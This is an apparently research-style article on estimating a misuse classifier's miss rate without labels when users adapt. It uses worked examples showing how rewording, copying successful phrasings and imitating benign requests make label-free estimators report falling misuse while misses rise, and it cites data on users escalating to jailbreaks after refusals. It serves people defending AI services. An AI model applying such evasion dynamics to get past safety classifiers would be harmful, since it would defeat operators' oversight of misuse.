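# Estimating a classifier's error without labels: natural shift versus shift chosen by an adversary

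## Measuring a misuse classifier without labels when its users adapt

A misuse classifier reads what people send to an online service, often a chat assistant that runs on a large language model, and sorts each conversation as harmful or benign. The operator then refuses the conversations marked harmful or sends them to a reviewer. Before launch, the operator can measure the classifier's error rate on test conversations that people have labelled by hand. After launch, conversations arrive without labels, and the old error rate may no longer apply because the traffic may have changed. Label-free estimation methods use statistics to update the error rate from the new, unlabelled inputs. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on changes that nobody aimed at the classifier, such as a new hospital, a new camera or a later year. Misuse traffic also changes because the people behind it try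 to evade the classifier and learn from each refusal and each answer what gets through. It is unclear whether the estimates stay accurate under that kind of change.

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a week, of which 200 are harmful. The classifier catches 180 of those and passes 20. It also wrongly flags 998 of the 99,800 benign conversations, or 1%. The *miss rate*, also called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier passes as benign, here 10%. Its complement is the catch rate, or recall, here 90%. The *prevalence* is the share of all inputs that are harmful, here 0.2%. Suppose also that harmful requests come in two phrasings. Phrasing A makes up 90% of them, and the classifier catches it 98% of the time. Phrasing B makes up the other 10%, and the classifier catches it 18% of the time. Together these give the overall catch rate of 90%.

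### Why labels run short after launch

The most obvious obstacle is that there are too many conversations for people to read. Anthropic's *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use*, which describes a system for summarising how people use AI assistants, puts the traffic at millions of messages a day. Misses are also rare. In the invented service, the classifier passed 98,822 conversations, including 20 misses, so a reviewer reading passed conversations at random would get through nearly 5,000 for each miss, on average. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) say that prevalence studies at the image-sharing platform Pinterest used to be infrequent because human review was expensive and slow. User complaints cannot replace this review, since people under-report many harms and,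 as Dobi and colleagues note, some users do not report content that they were looking for. Those users are most of the problem on a chat service, because the person who sees a harmful answer is usually the person who asked for it.

The labels an operator does get tend to come from conversations that already looked suspicious. Microsoft's *abuse monitoring* page describes how people or other models review prompts and outputs that a classifier has flagged or that fit a suspicious pattern of use. Such review shows how many flags were mistaken, but not how many harmful conversations went unflagged. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a study of detectors for psychologically risky chatbot behaviour. On outside collections of conversations, they hand-checked only the responses their detectors had flagged, so they could estimate precision (the share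 of flags that are correct) but not recall or prevalence.

Lending has the reverse problem: a bank finds out who repays only among the applicants its model accepted. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives this example alongside fraud, where the bank waits weeks for confirmation of a disputed charge. Late labels are a nuisance when the world changes slowly, and they are much less useful when the people being observed can change their approach within hours.

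### What an estimator takes in and gives out

The *source data* are the labelled conversations that the operator used to train and validate the classifier, and the *target data* are the unlabelled inputs that the classifier now receives. For the invented service, the source data might be a test set from last spring and the target data this week's 100,000 conversations. A *label-free estimator* uses the classifier and both datasets to predict the error rate on the target data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) formally defines the task for radar as using a trained detector, the echoes from its training stage and unlabelled echoes from the place of deployment to estimate, as closely as possible, the error rate that could be calculated if the deployment echoes were labelled.

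Unlabelled inputs alone cannot determine that error rate. Two weeks of traffic could contain the same texts but differ in how many of the senders meant harm. Every method therefore assumes that something stayed the same between source and target, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume stayed the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) identifies the usual assumption as a fixed P(Y | X), the probability of each label Y given the input X. Under a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but P(Y | X) does not. For instance, exam season might double the number of chemistry questions without making any particular question more or less likely to be harmful.

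Under *label shift*, the prevalence of each class changes while the inputs within each class keep the same distribution. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) writes this as p<sub>t</sub>(y) ≠ p<sub>s</sub>(y) and p<sub>t</sub>(x | y) = p<sub>s</sub>(x | y), where s is the source and t is the target. Suppose a news story doubles the harmful requests from 200 to 400 in 100,000, and they keep their 90-to-10 split between phrasings A and B. The classifier now misses 40 conversations instead of 20, but the miss rate is still 10%, and accuracy drops from 98.98% to 98.96%. Because accuracy changes with prevalence even when the error rate within each class does not, Prati and de Faria instead monitor recall and its counterpart for the benign class. Recall is unaffected by the shift only as long as the mix of requests within the harmful class stays the same.

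Some estimators rely on the classifier's confidence and need it to be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the classifier is right. If a calibrated classifier gives each of a hundred conversations an 80% probability of harm, about 80 of them are harmful. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* uses a stricter definition, which requires the stated probability to equal the true one for every input. Under either definition, a classifier calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another. An operator who has checked calibration on source data therefore still needs to check it on target data, which requires the missing labels.

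### Shift that responds to the classifier

A *natural shift* is a change in the inputs that is not a response to the classifier. In the radar case, for example, the terrain and weather change, but not in response to the detector. An *adversarially chosen shift* is a change made by people who want the classifier to err and who respond to what it does. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish it from ordinary drift (their word for any change in the data over time) in three ways. First, only the malicious class changes. Second, it changes in response to the deployed classifier, because attackers gather information about that classifier before they try to evade it. Third, the change is meant to defeat the classifier, so it counts as adversarial only if performance drops.

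According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, read the results and revise the code until no scanner detects it. Different scanners would have led to different revisions. Sethi and Kantardzic see some benefit in this dependence, since a designer who chooses the classifier also partly controls where the attacks can go. But the dependence mostly makes estimation harder, because how traffic moved under last year's classifier is weak evidence of how it will move under this year's.

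Sethi and Kantardzic, following earlier work, use the term data nullification for the extreme case, in which attackers know so much about the training data that they mimic benign samples perfectly. The two classes then overlap, and retraining on the same features cannot separate them. An estimator that receives only those features would also have no basis for estimating the classifier's error.

For simplicity, the example assumes that only malicious traffic changes, which is an idealisation, at least for a chat service. Of the 1,178 conversations that the invented classifier flags each week, 998 (about 85%) are benign, and many of the people wrongly turned away will reword their requests too. A real operator would have to separate the effects of both groups rewording at once.

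### Performative prediction and users who try again

The general theory of such feedback goes by the name of *performative prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, start from a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate in consequence and thereby makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and labels that results when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk,

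PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ),

with Z an input together with its label and ℓ the loss, for example 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. In ordinary machine learning D has no θ in it. Here the choice of model enters twice, once through its errors and once through the data on which it makes them.

Strategic classification, in which people alter their features to obtain a better decision, is a special case of performativity. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, count adversarial manipulation as another, and observe that theories of distribution shift usually treat the target distribution as fixed. Under performativity, the target distribution D(θ) depends on the deployed classifier. If an operator compares a candidate classifier with the current one on this week's traffic, both are tested on the distribution induced by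 the current classifier. The candidate will face its own distribution once deployed, and no samples from that distribution are available yet.

D(θ) can be almost anything, so it helps to have a specific model of how users react. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, propose one that they call "resample if rejected". Their motivating case is social media, where people whose posts a moderation system has rejected post the same content again in other words. The procedure has two steps:

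1. A user draws a request x from a base distribution p.
2. The classifier rejects it with probability g(x). If it accepts, x stands. If it rejects, the user draws once more from p, and the second draw stands whatever it is.

The resulting distribution is p(x) · (1 − g(x) + C), where C is the average probability of rejection. Requests with a below-average chance of rejection become more common, and the others become rarer.

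For the invented service's harmful requests, where C = 0.9, the formula gives phrasing A a share of 0.9 × (1 − 0.98 + 0.9) = 82.8% and phrasing B a share of 0.1 × (1 − 0.18 + 0.9) = 17.2%. The classifier catches 84.2% of this mix, down from 90%. The drop is modest because a single blind redraw usually produces phrasing A again. If users instead redraw until a request passes, the final requests are 18% A and 82% B.

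Real users try again after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined two public collections of conversations with 15 deployed language models and had another model sort the 3,046 messages that users sent directly after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% retried or rephrased the request and another 20% escalated with jailbreak tactics, meaning manipulative prompts such as role-play or threats. After an answer without refusal, the jailbreak share was 6.5%. These figures cover only people who stayed in the conversation, and the refusals came from the chat models themselves rather than from a separate classifier. The users in both collections also lean towards enthusiasts and testers. The exact percentages probably do not carry over to other services, but it seems safe to say that rewording is a common reaction.

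Other users give up. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. This also changes the mix of phrasings, because the classifier refuses phrasing A far more often than phrasing B.

### What one week of copying does

Suppose the following week's harmful requests have the same mix of phrasings as the ones that got through. The classifier missed 2% of the 180 requests in phrasing A, an expected 3.6, and 82% of the 20 in phrasing B, an expected 16.4. The requests that got through were therefore 18% A and 82% B, the same proportions that users reach by redrawing until a request passes. If there are again 200 harmful requests, the classifier catches 0.18 × 98% + 0.82 × 18% = 32.4% of them.

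| | First week | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in phrasing A | 180 | 36 |
| Harmful requests in phrasing B | 20 | 164 |
| Harmful requests caught | 180 | about 65 |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | about 135 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 67.6% |
| Benign conversations wrongly flagged | 998 | 998 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.98% | 98.87% |

This calculation assumes only that people repeat what succeeded and drop what failed. They don't need to know that a classifier exists or why phrasing B works. Sethi and Kantardzic, by contrast, describe an adversary who probes the classifier with crafted samples and then exploits what the probes reveal. The shift here still has all three marks: benign traffic has not changed, the new mix of phrasings is the old one weighted by each phrasing's chance of passing, and performance on misuse has collapsed.

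The calculation assumes that people copy the phrasing and not the exact text. A deterministic classifier would pass every exact copy of a successful request, so its catch rate on those copies would be zero. The calculation also covers only one round of copying. If the same users copy again a week later, phrasing B makes up more than 99% of harmful requests and the catch rate falls to about 18.4%. This goes beyond the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, which assigns a single distribution to each deployed model regardless of date, because here the same classifier has received requests from three distributions over three weeks.

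Departures alone would produce the same miss rate but a different number of missed requests. If every refused user left for good and only the 20 successful ones came back, with the same mix of phrasings, the classifier would again miss 67.6% of harmful requests, or about 14 conversations. An operator needs both the miss rate and the prevalence of harmful requests to tell the two situations apart.

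Copying also violates the assumptions that estimators rely on. The label shift assumption fails because the mix of phrasings within the harmful class changes while prevalence stays at 0.2%. The covariate shift assumption holds only if ordinary users never write in phrasing B. If some do, the phrasing becomes a stronger sign of harm than it was in the source data, because the harmful conversations that use it rise from 20 to 164 while the number of innocent ones stays the same.

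Overall accuracy falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point while misses rise nearly sevenfold, because benign conversations outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1. A classifier that passed everything would be 99.8% accurate, better than the working one in either week. The review queue is, if anything, more misleading. Reviewers who see only flagged conversations would confirm about 65 harmful ones, down from 180, and could easily conclude that misuse had fallen by almost two thirds. An estimator can therefore predict accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point and still be useless to this operator, who needs to know the miss rate.

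## Theory: reweighting the old data and correcting for prevalence

An estimator needs an assumption about what stayed the same between source and target, however much data it has. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even perfect knowledge of the source distribution, labels included, and of the target inputs does not determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data. That accuracy can be determined only when some restriction on the shift leaves a single possible P(Y | X) for the target inputs.

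The proof starts with two versions of P(Y | X) that both fit all the available data and assumptions but disagree about some inputs. We can then build a classifier that answers "benign" wherever the first version gives a higher probability of harm than the second, and "harmful" wherever it gives a lower one. This classifier makes more errors if the first version is true than if the second is, but the available data are the same either way, so no method can work for every classifier and every kind of shift. A method may still work for a particular classifier, since its errors can add up to the same total under both versions.

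### Same inputs, different errors

In a simple example, a clinic sees 1,000 patients in August, 100 of whom have flu. Of those 100, 90 cough, as do 90 of the 900 without flu. A crude classifier diagnoses flu in exactly the patients who cough. In January, 260 of 1,000 patients cough, up from 180 in August.

Two explanations fit these figures. An epidemic may have doubled the number of flu patients without changing their symptoms (a label shift). Or the clinic may have taken over coughing patients from a neighbouring practice, in which case half of the coughers have flu, as in August (a covariate shift).

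| January | Epidemic | Referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who cough | 260 | 260 |
| Patients who do not cough | 740 | 740 |
| Patients with flu | 200 | about 139 |
| Flu patients the classifier misses | 20 | about 9 |
| Healthy patients it diagnoses with flu | 80 | 130 |
| Total errors | 100 | about 139 |

The classifier's inputs and outputs are identical in both columns, so the operator cannot determine from them which column is true. Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves. They show that any method that consistently estimates the error under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

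Misuse is a harder case because the same text can be harmful or legitimate depending on who wrote it. After one week of copying, the invented classifier passes about 135 harmful conversations. If 115 of those had instead come from people with a legitimate purpose, such as locksmiths rather than burglars, every text and flag would be the same, but the classifier would have missed about 20 harmful conversations.

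An older line of work reached a similar result for *domain adaptation*, training a classifier for the target data from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) place points at equal distances along a line. The source data fall only on the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target data fall only on the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Technically P(Y | X) has not changed, because no point occurs in both datasets. The points can also be so close together that no simple classifier can reliably distinguish the two sets of inputs. Yet a classifier that is perfect on the source data can be wrong on nearly all the target data.

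If the target points had label 0 instead, the learner would have received the same data. For any classifier it produces, the error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Estimating the error is no easier than learning here, because a classifier that always answers 0 has an error rate of 0% in one case and 100% in the other.

Ben-David and colleagues also say it would be enough for the source and target inputs to be similar and for some single classifier of the chosen type to do well on both datasets. The second condition depends on target labels, so an operator without them has to assume it holds. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner add that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples required can grow without bound as the number of possible inputs grows. That is discouraging for text, where the number of possible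 inputs is practically unlimited. They did find settings where most of the sample can be unlabelled target data, so unlabelled traffic can provably help when the assumptions are strong enough.

### Reweighting the old data

If P(Y | X) really is fixed, the operator can estimate the target error by counting each labelled source example more or less heavily, depending on how common its kind of input has become. This is *importance weighting*:

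target error = E<sub>source</sub>[ w(x) · 1{f(x) ≠ y} ], where w(x) = p<sub>t</sub>(x) / p<sub>s</sub>(x).

The term 1{f(x) ≠ y} equals 1 when the classifier f is wrong and 0 otherwise. In the clinic, coughers went from 18% to 26% of patients, so each cougher from August gets a weight of 26/18 = 1.44 and each other patient gets a weight of 74/82 = 0.90. With these weights, the 90 false diagnoses become 130 and the 10 misses become 9. These figures are in the "Referrals" column of the table.

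Besides a fixed P(Y | X), the formula needs *overlap*, meaning that every kind of input in the target data also occurs in the source data. Without overlap, p<sub>s</sub>(x) is zero for some target inputs and their weight is undefined.

Importance weighting can correct for the copying in the running example if conditions are favourable. Suppose only people with harmful requests write in phrasings A and B, and the labelled data contain both in the first week's proportions. Phrasing A fell from 180 requests to 36, so its weight is 0.2. Phrasing B rose from 20 to 164, so its weight is 8.2. Weighting reduces the expected misses in phrasing A from 3.6 to 0.7 and raises those in phrasing B from 16.4 to 134.5. The total is 135.2, which is correct.

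The estimate rests on very few labels, though. If the source data contain 20 harmful conversations in phrasing B, the standard error of the miss rate for that phrasing is about 9 percentage points, or 14 of this week's 164 requests. Adaptation probably makes this problem worse in general. Users move towards requests that the classifier handles badly, often because its makers had few labelled examples like them. Reweighting then gives the largest weights to the kinds of request with the fewest labels.

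### New phrasings and familiar ones

Now suppose the 164 evaders use a phrasing C that does not occur in the labelled data. The weighted average includes only source examples, so phrasing C contributes nothing to it. The estimate is 0.7 misses, all from phrasing A, whether the classifier catches every request in phrasing C or none.

An operator who compared texts word for word would not notice 164 conversations that resemble nothing in the source data, because nearly every conversation would look new. Ben-David and colleagues observe that when possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both datasets. If none does, any labels are consistent with a fixed P(Y | X). In practice the operator has to compare summaries of conversations, such as their topics or the classifier's scores. According to Garg and colleagues, this is legitimate only if the summary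 h(x) contains all the information in x that helps to predict the label. A summary by topic does not meet this condition if a disguised request shares its topic with thousands of innocent ones.

Imitation exploits this gap, and overlap does not prevent it. Suppose that 5,000 conversations a week ask for help with crime fiction, and that the classifier misses all 5 of the harmful ones. The 164 evaders now present their requests as crime fiction too, so the category grows to 5,164 conversations and gets a weight of 1.03. Importance weighting therefore predicts about 5 misses in the category, but the true number is 169. The probability of harm given this kind of input has risen from 0.1% to 3.3%, while the category has grown too little to alarm anyone.

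Finding features on which the old and new inputs match more closely doesn't help. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is low, but the target error is high. The inputs within each class change between source and target, as they do when harmful requests start to look like fiction.

How the operator defines harm determines whether P(Y | X) can stay fixed. If a policy defines harm by the text alone, for example by prohibiting any threat against a named person, identical texts always have the same label, whoever sends them. P(Y | X) is then fixed by definition, as long as X is the whole text. An evader can still break overlap or exploit details that the operator's summary of the text leaves out.

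Under other policies, whether a request is harmful depends on the asker's purpose. A question about opening a lock without its key is harmless from a locked-out tenant and harmful from a burglar. If burglars learn that the tenant's wording gets an answer, they will use it, and the same text becomes more likely to be harmful than it was in the source data. More detail about the text cannot correct for this, because the text does not reveal the asker's purpose. Context such as the account's history may help, but only to the extent that burglars do not imitate that too.

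When the assumption fails, reweighting can be worse than doing nothing. Ben-David and colleagues show this with source inputs spread evenly along a line. The inputs have label 1 except in a narrow band near the right-hand end, where they have label 0. Beyond the band is a still narrower strip with label 1 again, and all the target inputs come from that strip. Without weights, a learner restricted to a single cut-off labels both the band and the strip 0. Reweighting makes it label the strip 1. The learner sees the same data whatever the target labels are, but reweighting takes its target error from 100% to zero if those labels are 1, as in the source data, and from zero to 100% if they are 0.

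### Correcting for prevalence

The epidemic column of the clinic example calls for a different correction, one that assumes label shift. The operator knows the catch rate and the false alarm rate (the share of benign inputs that the classifier flags) from the source data, and can count flags in the target data. Flags come from harmful inputs the classifier catches and from benign inputs it flags by mistake:

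flag rate = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate.

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

This formula comes from epidemiology, where it corrects for imperfect diagnostic tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to evaluations in which one language model grades another's answers.

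Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, generalise the idea to any number of classes. Their motivating case is a pneumonia classifier that reports 0.1% positives for several months and then 5% in January. They replace the two error rates by a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, and invert the matrix to recover the new prevalences. The method needs three conditions:

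1. The shift is a label shift.
2. Every class in the target data also occurs in the source data.
3. The confusion matrix is invertible, which for two classes means that the catch rate differs from the false alarm rate.

The first condition matters most. It keeps the error rates measured on source data valid, because the classifier's answer depends on the true class only through the input. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated.

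The correction works well when only prevalence changes, which makes it useful for an ordinary rise or fall in demand. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested it with calibration data whose share of positives did not match the test data. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.007, while another method, which calibrates continuous scores, was off by 0.14 at the largest mismatches.

For the invented service in its first week, the formula gives (1.178% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.2%, or 200 harmful conversations, which is correct. After one week of copying, flags fall from 1,178 to about 1,063, and the formula gives (1.063% − 1%) / 89%, or about 71 harmful conversations. An operator who assumes the miss rate is still 10% would infer about 7 misses. In fact, there are still 200 harmful conversations, and the classifier misses 135 of them.

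The estimate moves in the wrong direction because the miss rate is an input to the formula and never an output. Every fall in flags has to count as a fall in misuse. If c is the old catch rate, c′ the new one and a the unchanged false alarm rate, the formula returns

estimated prevalence = true prevalence × (c′ − a) / (c − a).

As evasion improves, c′ shrinks and the operator sees less misuse. Once the classifier flags harmful requests no more often than benign ones, the estimated prevalence is zero. The table below continues the example through a second round of copying and adds a case where the number of harmful requests also rises.

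| | First week | After one round of copying | After two rounds | One round, with more misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,178 | 1,063 | 1,035 | 1,178 |
| Harmful conversations, true | 200 | 200 | 200 | 567 |
| Harmful conversations, estimated | 200 | 71 | 39 | 200 |
| Misses, true | 20 | 135 | 163 | 383 |
| Misses, estimated | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20 |

The last column is perhaps the most worrying, because the flag rate is exactly what it was in the first week even though misuse has nearly tripled and misses have risen nineteenfold. Lipton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the distribution of the classifier's outputs stays the same if and only if the prevalences do. The statistical test for shift that they propose on that basis would detect nothing here.

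Low prevalence makes the correction sensitive to measurement error, even without adaptation. Suppose the operator measured the 1% false alarm rate on 10,000 benign conversations. The standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points, and an error of that size would change the estimate by about 112 harmful conversations, more than half the true number. The labelled data should also contain a much larger share of harmful examples than real traffic does. For a perfect classifier, the error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove would require roughly 400 million labelled conversations if 0.2% of them were harmful, but roughly 2,500 if half were. Under the label shift assumption, the operator can add harmful examples as long as they are typical of their class.

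More refined methods keep the same assumption. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* describes the leading alternative to the confusion matrix, an expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm computes each input's class probabilities from a guess at the prevalences, averages those probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. The paper's own method first accepts the classifier's most confident answers, then revises the doubtful ones in order of confidence. Both methods use more information than a count of flags, but in both, a request that the classifier confidently passes as benign counts as evidence of low prevalence. An adversary who successfully imitates benign requests would therefore mislead them in much the same way.

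The operator can test the label-shift assumption, because under label shift every feature of harmful requests should give the same estimate of prevalence. Like reweighting, this test works only if the operator can recognise the two phrasings and innocent users avoid them. Phrasing A used to make up 90% of harmful requests, so the 36 requests in A imply 40 harmful requests in total. Phrasing B made up the other 10%, so the 164 requests in B imply 1,640. Because these estimates disagree, the operator can tell that the mix within the harmful class has changed.

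### Letting inputs and labels shift together

Real shifts often change inputs and labels at once. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) model this as *sparse joint shift*, in which the labels and a small number m of features can change together in any way. The remaining features must keep the same distribution, given the label and the features that shifted. In their example, the rate at which customers leave a company rises in some states and falls in others, but the customers who leave in a given state look as they did before.

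Their estimator, SEES, searches for weights w(x, y) that depend on the label and at most m features and make the reweighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. It then applies these weights to the classifier's known errors. For the answer to be unique, the remaining features must distinguish the classes, which also implies that at most half the features can shift.

Chen and colleagues tested SEES on COVID-19 test data. They raised the share of positive tests from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones, which changed the classifier's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points, the confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues 26.3, and a standard importance-weighting method 1.6. On three datasets with real differences between states or years, the version of SEES for continuous features was typically off by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage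 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the confusion-matrix method and 3.4 to 5.2 for importance weighting. The error usually grew as more features shifted.

Sparse joint shift fits one round of copying well if the operator records phrasing as a feature. Suppose that 480 innocent conversations a week also use phrasing B and that the classifier flags 1% of them. After copying, phrasing B appears in 644 conversations, of which the classifier flags about 34, or 5.33%. Applying the prevalence formula within phrasing B alone gives a harmful share of (5.33% − 1%) / (18% − 1%) = 25.5%, or 164 of the 644 conversations. This estimate is correct even though both the label shift and the covariate shift assumptions have failed.

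The estimate is now much noisier because the denominator is 17 percentage points instead of 89, and the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Random variation of 6 flags, which is normal for a count of 34, changes the estimate by about 35 conversations.

Users can break the new restriction too, by continuing to adapt. The calculation assumes that the classifier still catches 18% of harmful requests in phrasing B. If the 164 evaders send exact copies of requests that got through, a deterministic classifier catches none of them. The only conversations flagged in phrasing B are then about 5 innocent ones, and the formula gives a negative number of harmful ones. The operator could divide phrasing B into finer variants, but would need labelled examples of each, and people can reword a request in more ways than any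 list of features can cover. If harmful requests within a phrasing match innocent ones in every other recorded feature, the answer is not unique.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* considers a different case, where the population changes and its data is also recorded incorrectly. In one experiment, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave. When the researchers changed the mix of users, importance weighting estimated the classifier's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for keeping the old score. When they instead simulated a database fault that recorded half of the users as inactive, importance weighting had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for keeping the old score. Many users recorded as inactive were actually active and unlikely to leave, so the fault changed the probability of leaving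 given the recorded data, but not the probability given true activity.

A similar problem arises when a text doesn't reveal the writer's intent. Whether a request is harmful may depend on its purpose, but the classifier receives only the wording, and an adversary who adapts changes how a given purpose is worded.

The same experiment also tested *optimal transport*, which pairs new inputs with similar labelled ones and carries the labels over. This method suits shifts that change the recorded input but not the outcome. Its error was 0.05 for the database fault and 0.41 for the change in users. Rewording a harmful request also changes the input but not the label. In the running example, though, the method would have to match the 144 requests that disappeared from phrasing A with the 144 that appeared in phrasing B. Among 100,000 conversations, ordinary changes in benign traffic would probably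 hide such a small change.

The researchers handle both changes together by using logs that show what went wrong in the recording, such as which database lookups failed. They reproduce the fault on labelled reference data, then reweight those data using only variables that the fault did not affect. For the music service with missing data, this reduced the average error in estimated accuracy to 2.95 percentage points, compared with 4.87 for importance weighting and 13.45 for the old figure. The researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that the operator had identified them. In a twelve-week illustration, the method missed a sharp deterioration in week eight, when the share of departing subscribers nearly doubled for reasons the logs did not record.

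Instead of a fixed P(Y | X), the method requires an observable fault, reference data that cover the current values of the unaffected variables, and a fixed relationship between those variables and everything else, including the label. A chat service could log account age or time of day, which rewording a request would not change. But people with the same account age would now phrase harmful requests differently, so the relationship would not stay fixed. There is also no log of how they chose the new wording.

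## Theory: reading confidence and disagreement

Reweighting and prevalence correction apply old error counts to new traffic. Other estimators use the classifier's behaviour on the new inputs, either its confidence or how often a second model gives a different answer. These methods need no list of phrasings, but they work only if errors can be detected from the outputs. In *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) state the common assumption that a classifier makes most of its mistakes where its confidence is low. But people who evade a misuse classifier look for harmful requests that it scores as safe, so they tend to produce confident mistakes.

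### Average confidence

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. If it passes a conversation as 97% likely to be benign, its confidence is 97%, and the conversation counts as 0.03 expected errors. Averaging over the target data gives the simplest estimator:

estimated error = 1 − average confidence on target data.

The estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on the target data. Guard models are language models that classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) derives their confidence from the scores they give to label words such as "safe" and "unsafe".

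Benchmarks usually use the most likely class as the answer, but a misuse classifier may flag at much lower probabilities. In the invented service, only 180 of 1,178 flags are correct, so a calibrated harm score averages about 15% over flagged conversations. For simplicity, suppose every flagged conversation has this score. Suppose also, as in the sparse joint shift example, that 480 innocent conversations a week use phrasing B. In the first week, the classifier passes about 475 of these and 16 harmful conversations in the same phrasing, so a calibrated score for this passed group is about 3%.

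After one week of copying, there are 135 misses. Each has a score of 3%, so together they add only about 4 to the expected number of misses. The scores have not changed because the wording has not, but 22% of the passed conversations in phrasing B are now harmful.

| | First week | After copying, estimated | After copying, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20 | about 24 | about 135 |
| Benign conversations wrongly flagged | 998 | about 900 | 998 |
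| Miss rate | 10% | about 13% | 67.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.98% | 99.08% | 98.87% |

The estimated accuracy rises while the true accuracy falls. Each flag counts as 0.85 expected errors, so the expected errors drop when harmful requests move from flagged to passed. Copying also favours low harm scores, because a request gets through only if its score is below the flagging threshold. Requests that score far below the threshold can still pass after some rewording, so repeated copying probably makes the classifier even more confident in its misses.

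*Difference of confidences* allows for a classifier that is overconfident to begin with:

estimated error = source error + average confidence on source data − average confidence on target data.

If a classifier is 90% accurate on source data with an average confidence of 95%, and its average confidence falls to 88% on target data, average confidence gives an estimated error of 12%. Difference of confidences adds the 7-point drop in confidence to the 10% source error and gives 17%. This second estimate is correct if the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same on both datasets. In the invented service, both estimators are wrong after copying, and they give the same estimate because the gap was zero in the first week.

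Recalibrating on source data does not help. The standard technique, temperature scaling, divides all the classifier's raw scores by one number chosen on labelled source data. With two classes, this leaves the order of the harm scores unchanged, so a missed harmful conversation that scored below an innocent one still does.

Even an operator with some new labels could overlook the problem. *Expected calibration error*, the usual summary of calibration, groups predictions by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In the invented service it would rise from zero to only about 0.2 percentage points after copying, and Liu and colleagues regard only values above 10 as poor. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) finds the same problem in detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text a model reads. Benign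 inputs dominate a pooled calibration error, so the paper separately measures how confident the detector is when it misses an attack.

Guard models make confident mistakes in practice. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts the examples that a guard model misclassifies with more than 90% confidence, and finds that a model can rank harmful content very well and still have a high rate of such errors. Liu and colleagues found that, on a set of jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an expected calibration error of 34.9%.

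### Counting doubtful answers

Garg and colleagues avoid the need for calibrated probabilities with *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which has two steps:

1. On labelled source data, find the threshold t such that the share of examples with confidence below t equals the error rate.
2. On target data, report the share of inputs with confidence below t as the estimated error.

If a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 validation examples wrong, the threshold t is set just above the hundredth-lowest confidence. If 180 of 1,000 target inputs then fall below t, the estimated error is 18%. Garg and colleagues also try replacing confidence with negative entropy, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are on one class. With two classes, both scores rank inputs in the same order, so they give the same estimate.

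The 100 examples below t need not be the 100 errors. The two counts are equal whenever there are as many wrong answers above t as right answers below it, so ATC assumes that the shift preserves this balance.

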